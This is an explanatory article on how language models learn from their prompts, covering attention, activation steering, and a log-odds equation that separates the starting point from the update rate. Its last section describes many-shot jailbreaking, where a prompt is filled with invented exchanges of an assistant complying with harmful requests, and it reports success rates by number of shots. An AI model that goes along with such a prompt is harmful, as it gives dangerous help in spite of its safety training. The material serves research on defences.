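# Steering what a language model learns from its prompt

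## How a model learns from its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. They are set by training on a very large body of text and stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's behaviour still varies with the prompt, the text it has to continue. *In-context learning* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in the prompt, without any change to the weights.

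The term "in-context learning" goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) by Brown, Mann and colleagues, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. On most tasks, examples helped larger models more. Attackers can use the same ability against a model's developers, for instance in many-shot jailbreaking, where they fill the prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving.

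### Tokens, roles and shots

Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 worked examples. Windows have since grown, and researchers now study prompts with hundreds of examples.

Chat products divide the prompt into messages with roles. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions, user messages contain requests, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. Marker tokens show where each message begins, but the model receives the whole conversation as one sequence. Anyone who controls that text can therefore include invented exchanges between a user and the assistant.

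A *shot* is one worked example, a request with its answer, placed in the prompt. Zero-shot prompts contain only an instruction, one-shot prompts add a single example and few-shot prompts add more. Suppose a prompt lists three film reviews, each followed by the word "Sentiment", a colon and a label:

- I hated this film. Sentiment: negative
- A wonderful evening. Sentiment: positive
- Two hours of boredom. Sentiment: negative

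A fourth review, "I would happily watch it again", follows without a label. A capable model supplies "positive", although the prompt contains no instruction to judge reviews or choose between two words.

Researchers change what labels mean to test whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt or already knew how to judge reviews and only needed a hint about the format. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave a model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" permuted, so that the right answers contradicted the words' ordinary meaning. The model still moved towards the permuted labels as the number of shots grew. Its prior knowledge favoured the ordinary labels, so the new pairing must have come from the prompt.

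### Attention and the causal rule

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all current language models descend from it. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (96 in the largest GPT-3 model). Most of the computation in a layer processes each token separately. *Attention* is the operation that moves information from one token to another, so whatever a model learns from its shots has to reach the answer through attention.

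Take the last colon in the film-review prompt, the point where the model must produce a label. An attention layer computes its output there in four steps:

1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query encodes what sort of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what sort of information the token can supply, and the value is the content that will travel.
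2. It compares the colon's query with the key of each available token by taking their dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up). This gives one score per token. The layer divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, because long vectors would otherwise produce extreme scores and make training difficult.
3. The *softmax* function turns scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
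4. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results.

In symbols, with q for the colon's query, kⱼ and vⱼ for the key and value of token j, and d for the length of the key:

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

The weights are positive and sum to one, so if one token's weight rises, the combined weight of the others must fall. A layer runs this calculation many times in parallel, in *attention heads*. Each head has its own matrices and can weight the tokens differently.

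Language models add the *causal rule*, which restricts each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens. During training, the network predicts the next token at every position at once. Without the rule, it could read the answer from the next position, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The layer enforces the rule by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. Influence in a prompt therefore runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. The third review can affect how the model processes the fourth, but not the reverse. A system message at the top affects the reply only to the extent that later tokens attend to it, directly or through tokens in between.

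Some heads have a recognisable function. An *induction head* looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and copies information from whatever came next. At the last colon, it attends to "negative" and "positive", the words after the previous colons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found induction heads in small models with two attention layers and showed that these heads could account for in-context learning in those models.

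In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied larger models, with 3 to 34 billion weights, and scored every attention head on two separate contributions. *Task recognition* raises the candidate labels as a group, while *task learning* raises the correct label above the others. Different heads scored highly on each. Induction heads contributed mostly to recognition. In the main comparison, the strongest tenth of them ranked on average around the top 20% of heads for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Intervening on a model's attention could therefore impair its ability to recognize the format, its ability to learn the rule, or both, depending on which heads are affected.

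### The running vector and activation steering

A layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it. Each attention head contributes a vector, the layer's feed-forward part (the part that treats tokens separately) contributes another, and the sum passes to the next layer:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward part

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel for all the layers. A layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

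A researcher with access to the model's internals can add to the running total as well. *Activation steering* means adding a vector to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) to make some behaviour more or less likely. The usual way to find the vector is the difference-in-means recipe, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out in two formulas. The researcher collects a set A of prompts that show the behaviour to suppress and a set B that show the behaviour to encourage. The model processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations at one chosen layer, commonly at the last token of each prompt. Then:

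v = (average activation over B) − (average activation over A)

x ← x + αv

Here x is the activation at that layer when the model later handles a new prompt, and the number α sets the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of any single prompt's subject and leaves what separates the two sets. If the sets also differ in length, tone or topic, the vector will include that difference too.

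Versions of the recipe differ in how much data they use and where they add the resulting vector. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises them, Activation Addition subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position while the model generates text. Researchers usually choose the layer by testing on a separate set of prompts. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect elsewhere. They also found that at very large values of α, behaviour no longer changed in an orderly way. Researchers have not settled why the method works. The common explanation is that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so moving along a direction strengthens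 the concept.

### Probability and log odds

Raw probabilities are an awkward scale for comparing these effects. A rise from 0.25% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 95% look very different, yet both can result from the same push. *Log odds* bring this out. If a behaviour has probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 − p, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logistic function converts back:

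p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

| Log odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 to 403 | 0.25% |
| −3 | 1 to 20 | 4.7% |
| −1 | 1 to 2.7 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% |

Raising the log odds of a behaviour by 3 adds less than five percentage points to its probability when the log odds start at −6, about 45 points when they start at −3, and again less than five when they start at 3. Plotted against log odds, probability is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A model can therefore take in a good deal of evidence with hardly any visible change in its replies, then change abruptly over the next few examples. A test that records only whether the behaviour appeared will miss the early rise in log odds.

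Log odds also make evidence easy to add up. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the log odds after seeing evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus a term for the strength of the evidence. A behaviour's log odds before the model reads any examples are its *starting point*, or prior. The *update rate* is how far the log odds move per unit of evidence in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues base their account of prompting and steering on this sum, treating examples as evidence and a steering vector as a change to the starting point.

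### Two accounts of the learning

On one account, in-context learning is inference about which task or character the prompt involves. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", for which GPT-3's most probable continuation was "Polish". They argue that to predict ordinary documents well, a model has to infer the hidden concept behind each document, such as the pattern of a short biography in which nationality follows name. The same inference picks out the concept that the examples in a prompt share. Each further example is evidence against the other concepts, and their combined weight shrinks towards zero. Xie and colleagues proved this for text from an idealised random process, provided that the right concept differs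 enough from the others to outweigh how unusual the prompt is, since lists of unrelated facts are rare in normal writing. The proof does not cover everyday prompts, a limit that *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses.

The other account likens in-context learning to a brief round of training that happens while the model reads. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one simplified attention layer, without the softmax, can exactly reproduce one such step on examples in its prompt. Small networks trained on simple regression problems came to behave in almost the same way. The researchers expected this result to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do. *Learning without training*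 (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard design and shows that a transformer block reading some context gives the same output as the same block would give without that context if its weights were slightly different. These altered weights are a mathematical equivalent of what the computer does calculate; it never calculates them, and the real weights don't change.

The two accounts can both be true because they can answer different questions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier research by whether it describes what strategy a model follows, when in training the strategy appears, or how the network carries it out. Bayesian inference can describe the strategy, and gradient descent can describe how the network carries it out. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in *What learning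 algorithm is in-context learning?*, where they trained transformers on linear regression. The transformers' predictions matched those of gradient descent or other standard methods, depending on the depth of the network and the noise in the data, and approached those of a Bayesian estimator in wide, deep networks. This shows that the two accounts can fit together, but regression on lists of numbers is very different from conversation, so it doesn't establish that they do in a commercial chatbot.

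Evidence from language-like data mainly concerns the strategy. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for how performance should rise with the number of examples if the model were a Bayesian learner. They trained small models on artificial text and fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve best, with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a simple power law. It had no such advantage when they fitted the formulas to the whole curve. A good fit is only weak evidence about the mechanism, since quite different computations can produce the same curve.

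When Brown and colleagues defined in-context learning, they deliberately left open whether a model picks out a task it met in training or learns a new one. The answer may depend on the training. In the small transformers of Wurgaft and colleagues, more varied training tasks favoured a strategy that extended to new tasks. At intermediate levels of variety, however, longer training pushed the models back towards the tasks they had already seen.

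### Two places to intervene

A developer who wants to keep a model from learning bad habits from its prompt can try two approaches without first settling these questions. *Steering the output* pushes behaviour in a fixed direction by roughly the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The standard example is adding a difference-in-means vector at constant strength. *Steering the learning* changes how far behaviour moves with each added example, claim or turn of conversation, for instance by reducing the model's attention to the examples.

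A fixed push doesn't change the effect of each shot, so an attacker with room for more shots may be able to overcome it. Weakening the learning reduces the effect of every harmful shot. It may also reduce the effect of the three film reviews, and a user who relies on examples to explain a task would then need more of them or get worse answers. The choice between the two kinds of steering depends on how well each keeps working as the prompt grows and how much each weakens useful learning.

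## Shifting the starting point or changing how much each example counts

One equation has room for both kinds of steering. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the answers of several language models. It gives the log odds L of a behaviour after a model has read N shots that all display that behaviour:

L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of the behaviour is then p = σ(L), where σ is the logistic function. (Signs vary between equations in the paper. In this version a higher L always means more of the behaviour.) The symbols are:

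- b, the starting point.
- m, the steering strength, which the constant a converts into log odds.
- γ (gamma), the update rate.
- α (alpha), the discount on later shots, a number between 0 and 1. It has nothing to do with the α that stood for steering strength in the difference-in-means recipe.

Steering the output changes the term a·m, which does not contain N, while steering the learning changes γ or α and therefore how much each shot contributes.

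### Where the terms come from

The overall form, a starting point plus a term for the evidence, comes from Bayes' rule. The evidence term is the logarithm of the ratio of the shots' probability if the prompt calls for the behaviour to their probability if it doesn't.

To calculate that ratio, Bigelow and colleagues borrow a rule from research on how people learn concepts. Each label that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log likelihood by a fixed amount. If all N labels match the behaviour, the hypothesis "this behaviour" has no mismatches and its opposite has N. The evidence would grow in proportion to N, so 20 shots would count for twice as much as 10.

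Language models learn more slowly than that. Later shots add less than earlier ones, and earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking described the decline with a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth shot contribute A/n^α, where A is a constant, and add up the contributions with an integral:

∫₀ᴺ A·n^(−α) dn = (A / (1 − α))·N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

γ equals A/(1 − α). With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the total evidence is the square root of N. The first shot adds 1 to the log odds, the second adds 0.41 and the hundredth adds 0.05, but the total has no upper limit. This discount on later shots comes from observation, and Bayes' rule with the mismatch rule alone would not produce it.

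For the steering term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the behaviour corresponds to a direction d in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis) and that the log odds are d·x plus a constant, where x is the current activation. Adding m·d to the activation gives

d·(x + m·d) = d·x + m‖d‖²

The gain, m‖d‖², is the same for every x, so a is the squared length of d. Bigelow and colleagues estimated a from their data because a difference-in-means vector only approximates the true direction.

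*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same linear form in a different way. It analyses a simplified model in which steering acts on the vector that directly determines the next-token scores. Steering at strength s multiplies each token's probability by exp(s·M), where M measures how strongly the steering examples favour that token, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No" is therefore multiplied by exp(s·(M for "Yes" − M for "No")), so the logarithm of the ratio changes in proportion to s.

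Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change to the prior because it adds the same term to the sum whatever the input. A fixed amount of extra evidence would give the same sum. The comparison with learning requires only that the amount steering adds stays fixed as more examples are added to the prompt.

### How well the equation fits

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question consists of "Is the following statement something you would say?" and a statement. The answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer. The shots were earlier exchanges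 in which the assistant had answered in character. The researchers read p directly from the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

They tested 25 shot counts between 0 and 128 and steering strengths between −10 and 10, with 100 random sequences of shots for each combination. For each model and persona, they averaged the results over the 100 sequences and fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α. To test the equation, they repeatedly held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted it to the others and predicted the missing results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measurements. They also compared predicted and observed tipping points, the shot counts at which L passes zero, and repeated the whole procedure on other models and tasks.

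| Test | Correlation, all results | Correlation, tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Financial news with permuted labels | 0.96 | not given |
| Traits with a high starting point, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not given |

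The larger Llama model began to match a persona after only a few examples. Learning the permuted labels took far more examples.

These correlations are high partly because many of the measurements lie close to 0 or 1, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. Predicting the tipping points is a harder test. The researchers withheld some steering strengths but no shot counts, so the results support predictions for new steering strengths within 128 shots, while prompts with thousands of shots remain untested. The equation also describes averages over many prompts, so a particular prompt may reach its tipping point earlier or later.

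The steering term holds only within a limited range. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was roughly linear for m between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two personas. At much larger strengths, the answers drifted towards chance, a probability of 50%, even after many shots. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the behaviours non-linearly or not distinctly enough, or that their method of finding the vector may have failed. They used difference-in-means vectors throughout and treated every concept as binary, tracking only the probability of the permuted label even in the news task, which has three labels.

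The study varied steering strength and the number of shots, but not γ. One value of γ per persona was enough for all the moderate steering strengths, which is indirect evidence that moderate steering doesn't change the update rate. The study has no data on whether anything can change γ without changing the rest of the equation.

### Shift, rate and cap

Setting L to zero and solving for N gives the tipping point:

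N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

The formula applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the behaviour already has a probability of at least 50% with no shots in the prompt.

Suppose an unwanted behaviour has b = −6, which is a probability of 0.25%, and that γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the tipping point is 6² = 36 shots. A steering vector that shifts the log odds by −3 raises it to 9² = 81. Halving γ instead raises it to (6/0.5)² = 144, and doing both raises it to (9/0.5)² = 324. These constants are illustrative and don't describe any particular model. The table gives the log odds as the number of shots increases.

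| Shots | No steering | Shift of −3 | Half the rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −9 | −6 | −9 |
| 36 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| 81 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 144 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 324 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 91 | 44 | 41 |

The shift protects more than halving the rate does when there are fewer than 36 shots, and less when there are more. With no shots, halving the rate has no effect.

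At 10,000 shots neither measure makes any practical difference, because the evidence has reached √10,000 = 100. Holding the behaviour at even chances would take a fixed shift of −94, about 31 times the shift in the table. Since the useful range of m is limited, a developer may be unable to produce a shift that large without ruining the model's answers. Cutting γ from 1 to 0.06 would also hold the behaviour at even chances. Keeping the probability below 5% takes a shift of about −97, or a γ of about 0.03.

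Lowering the rate γ therefore delays the tipping point, but as long as γ is above zero, enough shots will still reach it. With α = 0.5, dividing γ by ten multiplies the tipping point by a hundred, from 36 shots to 3,600. A heavier discount also only delays the tipping point. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 with γ still at 1 moves it from 36 shots to 88.

Only two changes to how the model learns would prevent the tipping point altogether. One is a learning rate of zero, which ends learning from the shots. The other is a *cap* on the total evidence the shots can supply, however many there are. In the example, a cap of 4 would keep L at −2 or below, which corresponds to a probability of at most 12%. Some discounts act as a cap. If the nth shot contributes 1/n², the total never exceeds 1.65, but if it contributes 1/n, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. The context window also limits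 the total evidence because it limits N, but in a model with a long window that limit may be too high to help.

A cap and a shift can reinforce each other. With a cap of 8 and no steering, L could still reach 2, a probability of 88%. Adding a shift of −3 lowers that maximum to −1, or 27%.

All of these interventions also hinder useful learning. Suppose a user wants the model to adopt an unusual format with a starting point of −2. The model reaches even chances after 4 shots at γ = 1 but needs 16 at γ = 0.5. A cap of 4 still lets the model learn this format but blocks any task that starts at −6, which might well include learning permuted labels. A steering vector aimed at the harmful behaviour would ideally affect neither task.

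Slower learning also weakens corrections. If a prompt mixes shots for and against a behaviour, the mismatch rule makes the evidence proportional to the difference between the two counts. With the same constants, 100 harmful shots bring L to 4, and adding 50 shots of good conduct lowers it by 5.9, to −1.9. At half the rate, the harmful shots bring L only to −1, but the 50 good ones lower it by just 3. Bigelow and colleagues tested no mixed prompts, so this is only a prediction of their equation.

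### Vectors built from examples

The tipping point alone doesn't show which kind of steering a method performs, because a shift of −6 and a halved γ both put it at 144 shots. The two can be distinguished by running the same prompts with and without the method at several shot counts and comparing the log odds. A shift produces the same gap at every shot count, while halving γ produces a gap of 0.5 after one shot, 3 after 36 and 50 after 10,000.

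*In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaces the examples in a prompt with a vector added to the model's internal activations. The researchers compute the vector from the model's activations as it processes a set of demonstrations. For each new request, they leave out the demonstrations and add the vector at an adjustable strength. Liu and colleagues report better results than ordinary in-context learning and fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on tasks that include safety, style transfer and role-playing.

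The vector carries the result of earlier learning, but it does not change how the model learns from the current prompt. If an attacker adds 100 harmful shots, the vector stays the same. In-context vectors therefore belong with methods for steering the output. A vector computed from more examples does not automatically have a stronger effect. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with several shots and scaled them all to equal length. Those vectors had less effect than one computed from a single question, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

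COLD-Steer is closer to the borderline. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, ask how a model's activations would change if a developer took one step of gradient descent on a few examples, and then add an estimate of that change without touching the weights. In the simpler version the addition is

push = −(η/n)·Σᵢ gᵢ

Here n is the number of examples, η is the step size, and gᵢ is the direction of activation change that would most increase the error on example i. Dividing by n makes the sum an average, so the vector does not grow as the developer supplies more examples. Because the same vector goes into every prompt, the method is by definition steering the output, even though it imitates learning.

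Sharma and Trivedi also prove that the ordinary difference-in-means vector is a special case of this formula, for one choice of error measure. So if imitating a learning step counted as steering the learning, this vector would count too, even though it is the standard example of steering the output.

The other version of COLD-Steer depends on the prompt. It runs the model on the new prompt twice, once with the original weights and once with weights moved slightly along the gradient. It then scales up the difference between the two sets of activations, reverses its sign and adds it to the model's activations. On Llama-2-7b-chat, with 50 pairs of examples, this version raised the share of questions on which the model chose the target answer from 62% to 98% for refusal and from 70% to 96% for hallucination. On a test of preferring immediate rewards, the share fell from 76% to 60%. The simpler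 version and in-context vectors each left five of the seven scores in that comparison unchanged.

The stronger version's push varies with the prompt, so it does not meet the strict definition of steering the output. To count as steering the learning, the push must also change the effect of each added shot. Sharma and Trivedi's main experiments vary the number of examples used to create the push, which mostly left accuracy level, but not the number of opposing shots in the prompt. Measuring the gap at several shot counts would settle how to classify the method.

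### Learned prefix tokens

A developer can also place artificial tokens before the prompt and train their vectors by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights as they are. Such a prefix acts through attention, and its effect within one attention head has an exact form. He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived it:

new output = (1 − λ)·(output without the prefix) + λ·(contribution of the prefix)

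λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Earlier, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave three tokens attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Add a prefix token with a score of 2, and it takes a weight of 0.40. The other three weights fall to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, each of them 60% of what it was.

The formula has a part for each kind of steering. The factor 1 − λ shrinks everything the head takes from the prompt, including the examples, so it resembles a lower update rate. The added term resembles a steering vector. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that a method called LLaMA-Adapter applies softmax to the prefix and the prompt separately. Within the layer, the prefix therefore contributes its added term without taking any attention from the prompt.

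Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) pointed out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix can't change how much a head attends to one part of the prompt relative to another, because it shrinks every attention weight on the prompt by the same factor. They trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the model's weights worked, but a learned prefix did not, since the model still attended to the smallest numbers first. By the same reasoning, a prefix can't make a head ignore harmful shots while it goes on using helpful ones. That conclusion holds for a single layer, but *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* points out that a prefix in a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values in the layers above, and those changes can be selective.

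The share λ also shrinks as the prompt grows. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) identifies this problem for inputs that are long relative to the prefix. If the prompt in the numerical example contained a hundred times as many tokens with the same mix of scores, the prefix's share would drop from 40% to 0.7%. Its push and its damping of the shots would both weaken, and a developer needs them when the prompt contains a long run of harmful shots.

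Learned tokens can nevertheless have a large effect on learning, at least in a small model. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained a one-layer transformer to predict flips of coins of unknown bias. The trained network estimated the bias from the flips so far, much as a Bayesian would. They then optimised a prefix of six artificial vectors for a single coin with a bias of 0.2. With that prefix, the network in effect stopped updating, and predicted almost as well as a forecaster who knows the bias and gives the same forecast every time. No sequence of six real coin flips had the same effect.

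When a coin's bias can be anything between 0 and 1, the prior affects both the starting point and how much each example counts. A Bayesian with no prior knowledge who sees ten heads in a row raises their estimate of the chance of another head from 50% to 92%, or by 2.4 in log odds. If the same Bayesian has first seen 200 flips with 40 heads, the ten heads raise the estimate only from 20% to 24%, or by 0.2, because the strong prior evidence slows learning. The equation of Bigelow and colleagues separates the two effects because it allows only two hypotheses, and the weight of a new observation between two fixed hypotheses does not depend on the prior.

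Genewein and colleagues tested the tuned prefix only on flips from the 0.2 coin, so the experiment does not show that the network would keep its forecast in the face of contrary evidence. They optimised the prefix for sequences of 50 flips and saw slight degradation by 200. They also failed to find a prefix for a slightly richer task, in which the coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 and the network has to work out which, although changing the weights succeeded. So a prefix could nearly stop the network from learning from the flips, but could not adapt that learning to a new set of possible biases.

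In practice, developers train such tokens mainly to obtain a particular kind of output. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one token for each of 15 instructions, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. They adjusted each token's vector until the model's output probabilities resembled those it produced with the written instruction. A single token worked about as well as the written instruction. These tokens come after the user's request, so in the deeper layers their contribution depends on the request, and the fixed push in the formula no longer applies exactly. Any attention that a token takes still comes from the rest of the prompt.

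### Prefix steering

Prefix steering has a similar name but uses an existing steering vector instead of a learned token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or over a short span that begins there. After that, the model generates text without further intervention.

Zhu and Zhu compared steering only one or five tokens with steering every generated token. They tested four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, on five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, and did less damage to general ability. It even affected the format of final answers that came after long reasoning.

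They also proved that changing the activation of one existing token can, under certain conditions, have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. This change alters both the token's key and its value. If part of the change can alter the key without altering the value, a suitable vector can give the token the combination of attention and content that the added token would have supplied. The match is exact for one head, one query and a fixed context, and the error grows as the query moves away from the cases that match.

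If the steering vector makes one token attract more attention, softmax takes that attention from other tokens, including any examples in the prompt. A pure shift by a constant a·m therefore only approximates what activation steering does inside the network. The good fit that Bigelow and colleagues obtained suggests that the approximation is close for moderate steering strengths.

Zhu and Zhu leave open why such a brief push has a lasting effect. It may change some internal state that persists as the model writes, or it may change only the first few words, which the model then follows. In one of their examples, a model steered at the last prompt token began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse a dangerous request. If the effect lasts because of the opening words, the vector steers the output only briefly, and the model then learns in context from what it has already written. A lower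 update rate would then weaken the influence of the model's own refusal as well as that of an attacker's examples.

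## Many-shot jailbreaking and what safety training changes

Before releasing chat models, developers train them to refuse harmful requests. This *safety training* usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. It could make the model less likely to behave harmfully before it sees any examples, slow its learning of harmful behaviour from examples in the prompt, or both. Many-shot jailbreaking helps to tell these effects apart. If training only lowers the starting likelihood, the attack still works but needs more examples, whereas a model that learned nothing from harmful examples would resist it however many the prompt contained.

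### The attack

In 2024, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, described an attack made possible by longer context windows, the largest of which had grown from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* explains that each invented answer can run from a sentence to a few paragraphs, so hundreds of them need a long window. The attacker also needs direct access to the model through a programming interface, because ordinary chat websites did not let users insert invented replies.

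Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model. They used requests for harmful help, yes/no questions about malign personality traits, and innocent questions that the invented assistant had answered with insults. In their summary, the attack did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. For the requests for harmful help, they reported these attack success rates:

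| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Eliciting insults took far fewer shots, and about 8 worked more than half the time. After about 128 shots, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the malign answer to questions about psychopathy almost every time.

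The examples did not have to match the final request if they were varied enough. A mixture of all the categories except deception worked as well as examples of deception, but Claude 2.0 still refused to help with deception when every example concerned discrimination. This fits the account of in-context learning as inference about a character. Varied misconduct is evidence of an assistant that will answer anything, while a long run of discriminatory answers could also come from an assistant that misbehaves only in that way.

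### A power law in the number of shots

Success rates near zero hide the early effect of the shots, so Anil and colleagues also measured the *log loss* of harmful answers. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. It is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of shots n:

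loss = C·n^(−s) + F

F is a floor that the loss approaches as n grows. (The letters here differ from those in the paper, which reuses α and K.) If F is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(loss) = ln C − s·ln n

The *intercept*, ln C, measures how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start. Strictly, it describes the loss after one shot, since zero has no logarithm, but Anil and colleagues use it to measure behaviour without examples. The *slope*, s, measures how quickly the loss falls as shots accumulate.

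Reaching a target loss t takes (C/t)^(1/s) shots. If C is ten times t and s is 0.5, that makes 100 shots. Doubling C raises the number to 400, while halving s raises it to 10,000. An attacker with a long enough context window can make up for a higher intercept by adding shots, but a slope close to zero would require too many shots to fit.

Anil and colleagues also tested the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, covering trivia, logic and common sense, and the loss on correct answers again followed a power law. If the model learns good and bad behaviour by the same mechanism, a defence that stops it learning bad behaviour may well impair its learning of good behaviour too. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer shots, so their better in-context learning also made them easier to attack.

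A small mathematical model shows how attention could produce such a curve. In it, one attention head spreads its attention evenly over the shots and outputs the average of the information in them. As the number of shots, n, grows, the random error in that average shrinks, and the gap between the attack's expected success and its limit falls in proportion to 1/n. Anil and colleagues did not check whether Claude 2.0 works this way.

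### Intercepts rose and slopes stayed the same

Anil and colleagues then measured how the line changed during safety training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely before the attack began, but neither reduced the slope. Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answers, but this accounted for only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

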